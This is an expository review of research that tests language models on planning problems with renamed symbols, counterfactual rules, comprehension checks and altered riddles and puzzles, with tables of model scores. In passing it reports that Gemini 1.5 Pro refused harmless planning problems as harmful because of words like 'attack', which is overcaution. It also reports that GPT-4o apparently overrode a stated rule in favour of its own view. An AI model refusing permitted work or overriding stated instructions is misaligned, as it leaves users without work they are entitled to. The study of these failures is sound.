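One problem in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) starts with *a* on *b*, *b* on *c*, and *c* and *d* on the table. The goal is to have *a* on *d* and *c* on *a*. The shortest plan has six actions, whichever names we use:

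- Ordinary: unstack a from b, stack a on d, unstack b from c, put down b, pick up c, stack c on a.
- Misleading: feast a from b, overcome a from d, feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from a.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, use the length of the shortest plan as their measure of structural difficulty:

$$n^\star(\pi) = \min_{\mathbf{a}} \{\, |\mathbf{a}| : g \subseteq \Gamma(s_0, \mathbf{a}) \,\}$$

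Here $\pi$ is the problem, $s_0$ is the starting state, $g$ is the set of goal facts, and $\Gamma(s_0, \mathbf{a})$ is the state that results from carrying out the actions $\mathbf{a}$ in order. A renaming $\sigma$ gives each action and fact a distinct new name. A sequence $\mathbf{a}$ then solves $\pi$ exactly when $\sigma(\mathbf{a})$ solves $\sigma(\pi)$, so $n^\star(\sigma(\pi)) = n^\star(\pi)$. The possible states of $\pi$ and $\sigma(\pi)$, and the legal actions in each state, also correspond one to one.

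A classical planner is a program that searches through these states by the formal rules and treats names as arbitrary labels. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran the planner Fast Downward on 600 Blocksworld problems with ordinary, misleading and random names. It solved all 600 in every version, taking about a quarter of a second each.

### From a lower score to a verdict

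Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems, in which the symbols are renamed, into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of particular domains. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to GPT-4 in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, one with misleading names and none with random names. They concluded that any planning success by language models was probably due to pattern matching "rather than reasoning (which should be robust to name change)".

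Renaming the symbols makes a stronger case that a drop in score shows memorization, because the renamed problems don't require longer plans than the originals. GPT-4's score fell from 35 percent to almost zero, but we can learn little from that drop about how it happened.

Debnath and colleagues gave 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, first with ordinary names and then with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless ones. A program simulated each plan and accepted it only if every action was legal and the plan reached the goal. The model solved 27 problems (67.5 percent) with ordinary names, then 25, 19, 15 and 16 (40.0 percent) as more names were replaced.

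Qwen never refused a problem or declared one impossible. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to malformed actions, which break the required format, and inapplicable ones, which require facts that aren't true at that point. They don't give separate counts, which would have been useful because a malformed action may be only a copying error. The checker also rejected any action whose name was not on the renamed list, so a model that found the right move but used the original name, "stack", would have failed the problem.

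Forty problems is a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the first and last scores overlap slightly. But the model faced the same 40 problems each time, so chance is unlikely to explain a net loss of 11 unless the model also solved many that it had failed before. Comparing scores on different problems can be badly misleading. In an appendix, the same model solved 30.0 percent of one set of ordinary problems and 35.0 percent of a separately generated renamed set, as if renaming had helped. Its score on those ordinary problems was 37.5 points lower than its score on the first 40 before renaming, a larger difference than complete renaming made.

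In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested stronger models on much harder problems. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including elevator control, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some problems required plans of more than a thousand steps. In the renamed versions, random strings replaced the names of objects as well as actions and facts. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools.

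| Solver | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) | Drop (points) | Share of its successes lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 6 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 solved no problems after the renaming, but its score fell by only slightly more points than Gemini 3.1 Pro's because it had solved so few with ordinary names. Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 planning competition, on ordinary names and came within three problems of it on random ones. So whatever renaming showed about GPT-4 in 2023 does not hold for all language models.

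Stored answers cannot explain the ordinary scores here, since the problems were new and many of the plans were very long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from scratch, which works for any Blocksworld problem. If another model could start this procedure only on seeing words like "unstack", its method would be condition-specific, and it would fail the renamed version even though it had not recited answers to the ordinary one. Recall is more plausible for very small problems. Four blocks can be arranged in only 73 ways, which gives about 5,300 pairs of start and goal arrangements.

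### Problems the model recognized anyway

Google's models show their reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the renamed problems. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile (robots painting a floor) and Transport from their structure alone, but never identified the other four, Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. A model that recognizes a problem can translate it back into familiar terms, so its score on the renamed version may partly reflect earlier exposure.

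If Gemini had relied heavily on such exposure, its score should have dropped more in the domains it failed to recognize than in those it recognized. It solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. These are small numbers from single attempts, and its score in Transport rose from 30 to 34. Still, the results fit the researchers' conclusion that recognition does not account for most of Gemini's success.

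Even a weaker model can recognize a puzzle whose names have been replaced with random strings. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, on Blocksworld puzzles in 15 vocabularies. When the names were random strings, the model identified the game and matched each string to the usual action, using about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other vocabularies. The researchers suspect that its training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld.

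### Same structure, harder reading

Structural difficulty depends on the states, the legal moves and the length of the shortest plan. Reading difficulty is how hard it is to work out that structure from the text and keep track of it while planning. Renaming the symbols leaves the structural difficulty unchanged but can greatly increase the reading difficulty.

Ordinary names give a solver useful information. Anyone who reads that the hand is holding a block knows that the hand is not empty. With random strings, the solver has to work this out from the rules, by noticing that one fact disappears whenever the other appears. The rules are in the prompt either way, but with ordinary names the solver doesn't have to look them up at every step. People, too, often reason better about familiar content, as a later section describes. Renaming doesn't change the number of steps, but it can make each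 one less reliable. If reliability per action fell from 91 to 80 percent, the score for a four-action plan, the median length in Debnath and colleagues' Blocksworld set, would fall from 67.5 to about 40 percent.

The extra work shows in the length of the models' reasoning. QwQ-32B used an average of about 3,600 tokens on ordinary Blocksworld and 16,200 with the original misleading names, while its accuracy fell from 96 to 35 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote substantially more on renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. A model can give a wrong answer because it reaches such a limit when the new names slow its reading.

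The strongest evidence that reading matters comes from comparing different sets of new names. QwQ-32B's accuracy on the same 300 puzzles ranged from 5 to 47 percent across Kharlapenko and colleagues' vocabularies. It did worst when the names formed a coherent story, such as a court case or a gardening cycle, or suggested reversible pairs like "open" and "close". It did better with largely unrelated words. What the model had memorized about ordinary Blocksworld was the same throughout, so memorization cannot account for the 42-point range, though it could account for some of the loss common to all the vocabularies.

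Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity. As QwQ-32B reasoned, its representation of a word such as "attack" came to resemble its representations of the equivalent action under other names. The resemblance levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Inserting these later representations near the start of the reasoning raised accuracy, by as much as 10 points for some vocabularies. Even adding random noise in the model's early layers helped, which suggests that the words' usual meanings had been interfering. The model seems to have been learning the new vocabulary as it reasoned, which the ordinary version of the problem hardly requires.

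A misleading name can lead a model to a wrong inference, while a random string gives no help and is easy to miscopy, and neither is always worse. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 97.8 percent with ordinary names, 52.8 percent with misleading ones and 37.3 percent with random strings, though the random version also used a different prompt format. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no plans for the misleading version because it judged the requests harmful, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain", so that result doesn't measure its ability to plan.

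### Translating the names first

If models struggle because the names are hard to read, they should do better when they can deal with the names before planning. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*. They trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail, and used a conventional solver to confirm that each renamed problem still had a solution. They then asked the tested models to work out an everyday meaning for each name from the task description, rewrote the problems with those translations, and asked for a plan. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for Blocksworld and for a simple task of walking to an object on a small grid.

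| Model and task | Original names | Invented names | After translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, grid task | 100 | 60 | 98 |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92 | 40 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89 | 33 | 55 |

Translation recovered 38 of the 40 points o4-mini had lost on the grid task. The model could work out the names and plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. In Blocksworld, translation recovered less than half of each drop, but the translations were also worse. A third model, acting as judge, found that about half of each model's translated names in Blocksworld matched the originals in function, compared with 82 percent of o4-mini's on the grid task. The judge's ratings are rough, since it had accepted about a third of the invented Blocksworld names before any translation. We can't tell how much of the remaining drop comes from bad translations.

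In one problem that DeepSeek-R1 failed, two of the four blocks were named "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests" and "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically". With letters for names, the task is to rebuild a tower of A on B on C on D as C on A on D on B. DeepSeek-R1 lost track of which block was which, wrote "Perhaps the objects are not what I think", and submitted a plan whose first action it had already found to be illegal. Length alone does not explain why such names are hard, because on the grid task the invented names with which DeepSeek-R1 usually failed averaged 11 characters, while those with which it usually succeeded averaged 16.

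Obadinma and Zhu showed that a model can fail a renamed problem even though it can translate the problem back into familiar words and solve it. This result doesn't rule out memorization, because a stored answer or a condition-specific procedure would work again once the problem is in familiar words.

GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of the problems with misleading names even when Valmeekam and colleagues included the translation in the prompt. In the 2023 study, a checking program pointed out the errors in GPT-4's failed plans for up to 15 rounds. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 ordinary problems but only 5 of 50 with misleading names. GPT-4 did have to apply the translation while it planned, whereas Obadinma and Zhu rewrote the problem beforehand. Even so, a solver that has the translation and can often solve the ordinary version should solve more than 10 percent. The result suggests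 that GPT-4 is weak at combining translation with planning, but a model with that weakness need not have memorized its answers to the ordinary problems.

Testing people on renamed planning problems would help settle how much reading difficulty matters, but there appear to be no published results. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues showed 50 people an example and then asked each of them to solve one Blocksworld problem with ordinary names. Of the 50, 39 produced a valid plan. People might do much worse if the actions were called "feast" and "overcome", at least without paper to write down a translation. Until someone tests this, classical planners are the only solvers known to meet the standard that renaming should not affect reasoning, and they do so because they never use the meanings of names.

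## Checking whether the model understood the altered rule

A model can fail an altered task before it reaches the part being tested. Asked for 45 + 27 in base 9, it may overlook the words "base 9" and answer 72. It may misread them, treat 45 and 27 as ordinary numbers and convert only the total, which gives 80. Or it may understand the rule and then ignore it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered competition mathematics problems and well-known puzzles so that the familiar line of reasoning no longer worked. They found that reasoning models often overrode clearly stated conditions, and they sorted these failures into "interpretation overload", "input distrust" and "partial instruction attention".

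None of these failures shows how well the model can add in base 9. Comprehension checks are simpler questions meant to test whether the model understood the rule.

### A simpler question with a different answer

Wu and colleagues paired each task $f_w$ with a much simpler task $g_w$ in the same world $w$. They required an input $x'$ whose correct answer differs between the altered world and the default one:

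$$g_{w^{\text{cf}}}(x') \neq g_{w^{\text{default}}}(x')$$

The prompts for the check and the task describe the altered rule in the same way, so a correct answer on the check suggests that the model understands the description. The check is meant to be simpler than the task, but the researchers had no measure of simplicity and, as they acknowledged, relied on intuition.

For base 9, the model had to give the next number after a given one. After 18 comes 20, because 8 is the highest digit, but a model still counting in base 10 would answer 19. For ThonPy, an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1, the model had to evaluate one-line expressions such as `"qrstu"[4]`, which gives t in ThonPy and u in Python. In the drawing task, it had to include a straight line at the top of the picture before turning it upside down, so the line should end up at the bottom. For chess with the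 knights and bishops swapped, it had to say where those pieces start.

The table shows the check scores next to the task scores, all in percent. The models were given the "Let's think step by step" prompt, except in the base-9 check, which had only one version.

| Task | Model | Task, usual rule | Task, altered rule | Check, usual rule | Check, altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | GPT-4 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 100 | 90.0 |
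| | GPT-3.5 | 99.0 | 9.8 | 100 | 77.0 |
| | Claude | 98.7 | 0.9 | 100 | 47.5 |
| | PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 0.6 | 100 | 53.5 |
| Program output in ThonPy | GPT-4 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 10.6 | 94.1 | 25.9 |
| | Claude | 36.3 | 6.2 | 85.1 | 37.3 |
| Drawing, rotated 180 degrees | GPT-4 | 86.0 | 52.0 | 100 | 87.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 8.0 | 99.0 | 46.0 |
| Chess openings | GPT-4 | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 100 |
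| | PaLM-2 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 23.3 |

GPT-4 did well on every check. It always put the knights and bishops on the right squares, though it judged the openings hardly better than chance. The other models often failed the checks, so their drops in score are much harder to interpret.

Half of the 200 items in the base-9 check break the formal requirement because their answers are the same in base 9 and base 10. Wu and colleagues wanted to test whether a model knows when to carry and when not to, so they asked for the number that follows each of 100 numbers ending in 8 and 100 ending in 0. For those ending in 0, the base makes no difference: the number after 20 is 21 in both. A model that always answered in base 10 would therefore score 50 percent, about what Claude and PaLM-2 scored.

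### What a partial pass implies

Suppose a model takes in the altered rule on a share $c$ of the items. Let $s$ be its accuracy on those items and $g$ its accuracy on the rest. Its accuracy on the variant is then

$$A = c \cdot s + (1-c) \cdot g$$

Suppose a model scores 95 percent on the default task and 57 percent on the variant, and gets every item wrong when it misunderstands the rule. If it understood the rule on 60 percent of the items, its accuracy on those items, $s$, is 0.57 / 0.60, or 95 percent. That matches its default score, so misunderstanding explains the whole 38-point drop. If it understood the rule on 90 percent of the items, $s$ is only 63 percent, and most of the drop needs another explanation.

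With $D$ for the default score, the drop splits into a part due to misunderstanding and a part that remains after the model has understood:

$$D - A = (1-c)(D-g) + c\,(D-s)$$

We can apply this roughly to the scores above. In base 9 and ThonPy, $g$ is about zero because Wu and colleagues kept only items whose answers differ between the two rules. For base 9, we can estimate $c$, in percent, as 2 × (check score) − 100, assuming the model got every number ending in 0 right. For ThonPy, we can estimate $c$ by dividing the check score under the altered rule by the check score under the usual rule, which allows for mistakes unrelated to the new rule.

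| Task | Model | Estimated $c$ (%) | Drop (points) | Points due to misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | GPT-4 | 80 | 59.6 | 19.6 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 54 | 89.2 | 45.5 |
| | Claude | 0 | 97.8 | all |
| | PaLM-2 | 7 | 81.6 | 76.4 |
| Program output in ThonPy | GPT-4 | 91 | 48.7 | 6.5 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 28 | 43.4 | 39.1 |
| | Claude | 44 | 30.1 | 20.4 |

These figures depend on a model understanding the rule as often during the task as during the check, which nobody has verified. Still, the models differ widely, with misunderstanding accounting for at most a third of GPT-4's drop in base 9 and nearly all of Claude's and PaLM-2's.

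Wu and colleagues conceded that a low check score confounds the comparison, but argued that the gaps are often so large, "sometimes even dropping from near-perfect to near-zero", that they still strongly indicate procedures tied to the default conditions. The size of the gap can't support this, because a model that completely misunderstood the rule and always ignored the base would also score zero on these items.

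### Whether a failed check is itself overfitting

In another reply, Wu and colleagues wrote that if a model passes the check under the usual rule and fails it under the altered one, that difference also points to overfitting. This argument has some merit. Claude could always continue the count in base 10 but seldom in base 9, most likely because it had seen far less counting in base 9.

But the reply changes the claim. The drop in addition was supposed to show that the model's method of adding doesn't transfer, while a failed check shows that the model didn't register the base or couldn't count in it. If a student skips the words "in base 9" on an exam, the mistake is real, but we still don't know whether the student can add in base 9. Wu and colleagues made the same distinction when they introduced the checks, writing that a model that ignores the instructions has failed but may still be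 able to do the altered task.

The reply also repeats the original inference on a smaller scale. A lower check score under the altered rule points to overfitting only if the two versions of the check are equally hard and the wording was clear. Wording mattered a great deal in the drawing task, where Wu and colleagues tried two prompts and chose the one with the better check score for each model. Switching prompts lowered the check scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by more than 20 percent. Claude scored almost zero with the prompt that suited GPT-4, but with the other prompt it put the line in the right place in 54 to 99 percent of the altered drawings. If a failure disappears when the request is rephrased, it is weak evidence of overfitting.

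### What the check can miss

A comprehension check is itself a task, and a model can fail it for reasons unrelated to the rule. PaLM-2 placed only half of the knights and bishops correctly in ordinary chess, so its 23.3 percent with the pieces swapped is weak evidence about whether it noticed the swap. Another check used sentences with the object first and the subject last, so that "anna saw john" means that John saw Anna, and asked the model to put them back into normal English order. With the step-by-step prompt, Claude succeeded only 8 percent of the time, often failing because it copied the sentence unchanged. Yet on the main task, with the same word order, it found the subject and verb in 62 percent of sentences, compared with 51 percent in ordinary English. Without the step-by-step prompt, it scored 99 percent on the check. Discarding Claude's results because of the 8 percent would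 have excluded a model that could do the task.

A model that passes this check may still fail to apply the rule, for example by losing track of it partway through a long solution. In the task of locating objects in a room, Wu and colleagues had the model write the four compass directions and the positions of three objects in a single answer. With the compass rotated by 180 degrees, GPT-4 gave the directions correctly for all 100 rooms but placed all three objects correctly in only 9, compared with 98 under the usual compass. Guessing would have placed all three correctly in about 17 rooms.

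More recent models show a similar gap. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of worlds with different physical laws. Each model had to infer the laws, write them out in usable form, and make predictions from its own written version in a fresh session. This is a demanding comprehension check because the model must state the rule in its own words and can refer to that statement when predicting. In the hardest world, none of the 15 runs passed every stage. The models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often computed the wrong ratio because they reverted to standard physics.

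Like numbers ending in 0, a question about the direction of a change can be a poor check because the answer may be the same under both rules. One of Zhang's simpler worlds has the law $F = mv$, so a constant push produces a constant speed, and pushing for twice as long moves an object twice as far. In standard physics, an object starting from rest would go four times as far. Since "farther" is correct in both worlds, only the ratio distinguishes them.

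*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested choosing a rule separately from applying it consistently. The study gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language, along with the language's formal rules. In one altered version, plus and minus swap meanings, as do other pairs of operators. The models had to pick the rules that apply to a statement, predict the final values of the variables, or write out every step of the run. Only a handful ever wrote out a complete run correctly, and the best model did so 35 percent of the time. Long runs are hard under any rules, so these failures don't only reflect forgetting the altered rule, but passing a short check is weak evidence that a model can follow the rule through a long program. A model that applies the new rule correctly 98 percent of the time at each step will score 98 percent on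 one-step questions. It will get through a 20-step program, the median length of the human-written ones, 67 percent of the time, and through a 180-step program, the median for those a language model had translated from C++, less than 3 percent of the time.

A model can take in an altered rule and then stop applying it after a single intervening sentence. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, to interpret one word as another, for 870 pairs of words. Suppose "letter" now means "mouse", and the model has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 percent, so the model had taken it in. When an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the question, the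 model went back to preferring "mouse". This reversal isn't clearly an error, because the instruction gives "letter" a new meaning without taking the old one away from "mouse", so both words are acceptable.

The check may also test a different part of the rule from the one the task needs. A model could have learned from examples that 20 follows 18 in base 9 without connecting the counting sequence to addition, so it might still not know that 5 plus 7 is 13. The line in the drawing check moves from top to bottom whether the model rotates the picture by 180 degrees or flips it vertically, so a model that confused the two would pass. The same problem arises with questions about the next or previous letter in a shuffled alphabet, which a later section discusses.

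With people, we usually accept this risk, because someone who can count in base 9 probably understands what a base is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) spells out the assumption behind this inference. It calls a set of questions a "keystone" if every human misunderstanding of the concept would lead to at least one wrong answer. A keystone works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, but it works for a language model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as ours.

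Researchers tested whether seven models could apply concepts they could define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still got about 28 percent of classification questions wrong, and failed about 40 percent of the tasks in which they had to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. Not every such failure shows that the model misunderstood the concept, since rhyming also requires knowing how words sound. But a correct definition is clearly weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person, and the same is probably true of a correct answer to a question that checks the altered rule, such as "what comes after 18?"

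Analyzing only the items on which the model passed a check of its understanding introduces a bias. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard items, and a model solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones whenever it understands the rule. Its default score is 70 percent. Under the altered rule, it understands 90 percent of the easy items and 30 percent of the hard ones. Three quarters of the passed items are then easy, and the model scores 80 percent on them, so the altered task looks easier than the default one. If the altered rule also caused a real drop of ten points, the two scores would match and hide it. The comparison is fair only if the default score comes from the same items. Keeping only the models that pass has a similar effect, because those are the strongest models and their drops may not be typical.

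### Wrong answers that follow the usual rule

Wrong answers give information that a check can't, because they come from the task itself. A default-rule answer is a wrong answer that would have been right under the usual rule, such as 72 for 45 + 27 in base 9. Other mistakes suggest a cause other than applying the usual rule.

| Answer to 45 + 27 in base 9 | How a model could arrive at it |
|---|---|
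| 73 | Correct |
| 72 | It added in base 10 |
| 80 | It read the two numbers as base 10 and converted the total to base 9 |
| 66 | It converted both numbers to base 10, added them, and forgot to convert back |
| 63 | It added in base 9 but forgot to carry |

One answer proves little, but a pattern over hundreds of sums can be convincing. If most errors are default-rule answers like 72, the model isn't applying the new rule, whereas if most are like 63, it is applying the rule badly. Counting default-rule answers will still miss some lapses into that rule. The correct answer to 45 + 57 in base 9 is 113, but a model that carries at nine in the right-hand column and at ten in the next will answer 103, which is wrong in both bases.

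An answer that follows the usual rule doesn't show why the model used that rule instead of the altered one. Memorization is only one possible reason.

This diagnostic works only if the two rules give different answers. In base 9, 12 + 34 is 46, just as in base 10, because neither column reaches nine. About 24 percent of random two-digit sums in base 9 are like this, so a model that ignored the base would get that share right and seem to have some skill in base 9. Wu and colleagues left out such sums. They also filtered their programs, where the problem was far worse. Of 969 test cases that could run in ThonPy, only 113 had a different output from Python, so on the full set a model could have ignored ThonPy and still matched the correct output in 88 percent of cases.

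Including problems that the altered rule doesn't affect can hide a large drop. When GPT-4 was asked to write programs rather than predict their output, changing the numbering of list items lowered its score by 19 points over all 164 problems, from 87.4 to 68.2 percent. On the 53 problems where the numbering affects the result, its score fell by 42 points, from 82.5 to 40.5 percent.

Removing items can also unbalance the comparison. The remaining base-9 sums all have a column that adds up to nine or more, while about a quarter of random base-10 sums need no carrying. The imbalance hardly matters here, because even if GPT-4 got all of those easy base-10 sums right, it must have got at least 97.6 percent of the others right to reach its overall score.

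Yes-or-no questions limit what we can learn from errors. Wu and colleagues chose chess openings that are legal under exactly one of the two starting positions, so every wrong answer on the altered task matches the default rule. The overall score is still useful, because if GPT-4 had ignored the swap and judged every opening as well as it does in normal chess, it would have scored about 12 percent, well below its actual 53.6. GPT-4 could have been guessing, or it could have used the normal position for about 45 percent of the openings and the swapped one for the rest, with its usual accuracy in both. Both explanations predict the same score, and GPT-4's perfect score on the check doesn't show which is right.

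With more answer options, testers can count default-rule answers directly. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) includes 250 multiple-choice questions about 25 fictional worlds from films, games and television, and reports how often each model chose the answer that would be true in real life. GPT-4o was right on 92.0 percent of the questions and gave the real-life answer on 4.8 percent, or 60 percent of its errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 71.2 percent, but real-life answers made up 29 percent of its errors. If each question had three wrong options, guessing would make about a third of errors real-life answers, so Gemini's lower score doesn't show that it favoured them. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know these fictional worlds from its training and not need the rules in the prompt.

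### Rules that are false on purpose

Some tests check little more than whether the model understood the altered rule. In a task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tests on which larger models tend to do worse, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. The smallest models did better than chance, but in more than half of the model families, the largest model scored at chance or below. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a similar result for programs that swap two of Python's built-in functions, such as `len` and `print`. The models preferred the usual code, which the swap had made wrong. Guessing can't consistently produce scores below 50 percent on two-option questions, but a preference for the usual meaning can.

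The best models no longer have this problem with short redefinitions. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) ran 1,244 of the *Inverse Scaling* items on newer models. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 percent of the items and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 percent. When they deleted the redefinition, both models used the ordinary meaning on about 98 percent of the items, so the redefinition must have changed the models' answers. Removing the rule is a useful addition to any comprehension check and requires only a second run.

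DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning only 63.0 percent of the time. How often it took in the redefinition depends on $g$. If it used the ordinary meaning whenever it missed the redefinition, it took in the redefinition 63 percent of the time. If it guessed between two options instead, it took in the redefinition 26 percent of the time. Neither figure can safely be applied to another task. On Wu and Xiao's own questions about invented workplace vocabularies, the closely related DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 97 percent with the definitions and 70 percent without them.

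In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used false rules and longer problems. They took questions that came with a correct "if ... then ..." rule, replaced the rule's conclusion with a random wrong one, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the false rule. They distinguished "triggering errors", in which the model picks the wrong rule from several in the prompt, from "execution errors", in which it picks the right rule but doesn't draw the rule's conclusion. Triggering errors were common when a rule had many conditions, as in puzzles about family relationships, while execution errors were common when the conditions were simple and the conclusion contradicted common sense.

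Most scores fell when the rules were false, and Sun and colleagues concluded that true rules help partly by activating what a model already knows. But a failure to understand the rule doesn't easily explain the results on one task, sorting harmful texts into six categories. GPT-4o scored 99.7 percent with a true rule and 8.2 percent with a false one, while the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 99.7 percent with the true rule and 100 percent with the false one. When the researchers added two irrelevant rules to the false one, GPT-4o's score rose to 68.4 percent. A model that couldn't understand the false rule would be unlikely to improve when given irrelevant rules as well. GPT-4o may have understood the rule, recognized that it was false, and given the answer it took to be true.

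## Instructions that are unnatural or ambiguous

GPT-4o's answers under false rules suggest that a reader can understand a strange instruction and still conclude that the writer didn't mean it, or didn't mean it literally. The reader then answers a more sensible question, and the tester counts the answer as a failure on the altered task. A comprehension check can miss this problem.

### Repairing an odd question

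People do this with ordinary sentences. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* summarizes several experiments which found that people often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle, although it literally means that the candle received the daughter. Researchers still disagree about whether people form the wrong meaning as they read, or read the sentence correctly and go wrong only when they answer a question about it.

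One theory treats reading as a guess about what the writer meant, given that some errors creep in along the way. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives the rule:

$$P(S_i \mid S_p) \propto P(S_p \mid S_i) \cdot P(S_i)$$

Here $S_p$ is the sentence the reader perceives and $S_i$ is a sentence the writer may have intended. A correction is attractive if the corrected sentence is a likely thing to say and a small slip could have turned it into the sentence on the page.

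The same reasoning applies to altered riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the solver must explain how. The usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

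Suppose that for every person who means to ask the altered question, 1,000 mean to ask the famous one, and 5 of those 1,000 type "Monday" by mistake. Then five of the six people who send the altered text wanted the original riddle, so answering "the horse is called Sunday" will usually help. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a difficulty in designing such tests. Researchers change as few words as possible to keep the two versions comparable, and a one-word change looks like a typing error.

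The nine models in the study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9 percent of the original riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. The 100 people in the study showed the reverse pattern, solving 50.5 percent of the originals and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. The models looked for a trick in about half of the altered riddles, while people did so in 11.6 percent. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode. The prompt also called for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to point out that the question seemed to contain a mistake.

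The human scores suggest that the altered questions were fair, since most people took them as written. But most of these people didn't know the riddles. They solved only half of the originals, and the researchers excluded the eight answers from people who already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard a riddle can't mistake the altered version for a misquotation and answer the original instead. People who know the originals by heart would be a better comparison.

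Fascendini and colleagues also checked for memorization by giving each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more of a riddle the models could reproduce, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely they were to solve its altered version. The researchers suggest that the models were retrieving answers. Repair would produce the same pattern, because a reader has to remember the original to suspect a misprint. Both explanations involve memory, but a model that repairs the question might have been able to answer the altered one.

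The researchers considered a related objection, that looking for a trick is rational when nearly everything that resembles a riddle contains one. They replied that this only gives the behavior a different name, since the models still don't check whether the content calls for a trick. That criticism is fair but somewhat overstated. The content made some difference, since the models looked for a trick in 82.7 percent of the originals but only 49.7 percent of the altered versions. The criticism also doesn't show that the altered questions were too hard for the models, since GPT-5.4 can surely work out which day follows Sunday.

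### The same puzzle in a new setting

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models could solve such questions without cues to the original in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They made 97 famous puzzles trivial with small edits. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both take on the third color. They can never all become the same color. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. For 64 of the edited puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. The table shows the percentage of these 64 that four of the models each solved.

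| Model | Original puzzle | Edited puzzle | Edited puzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

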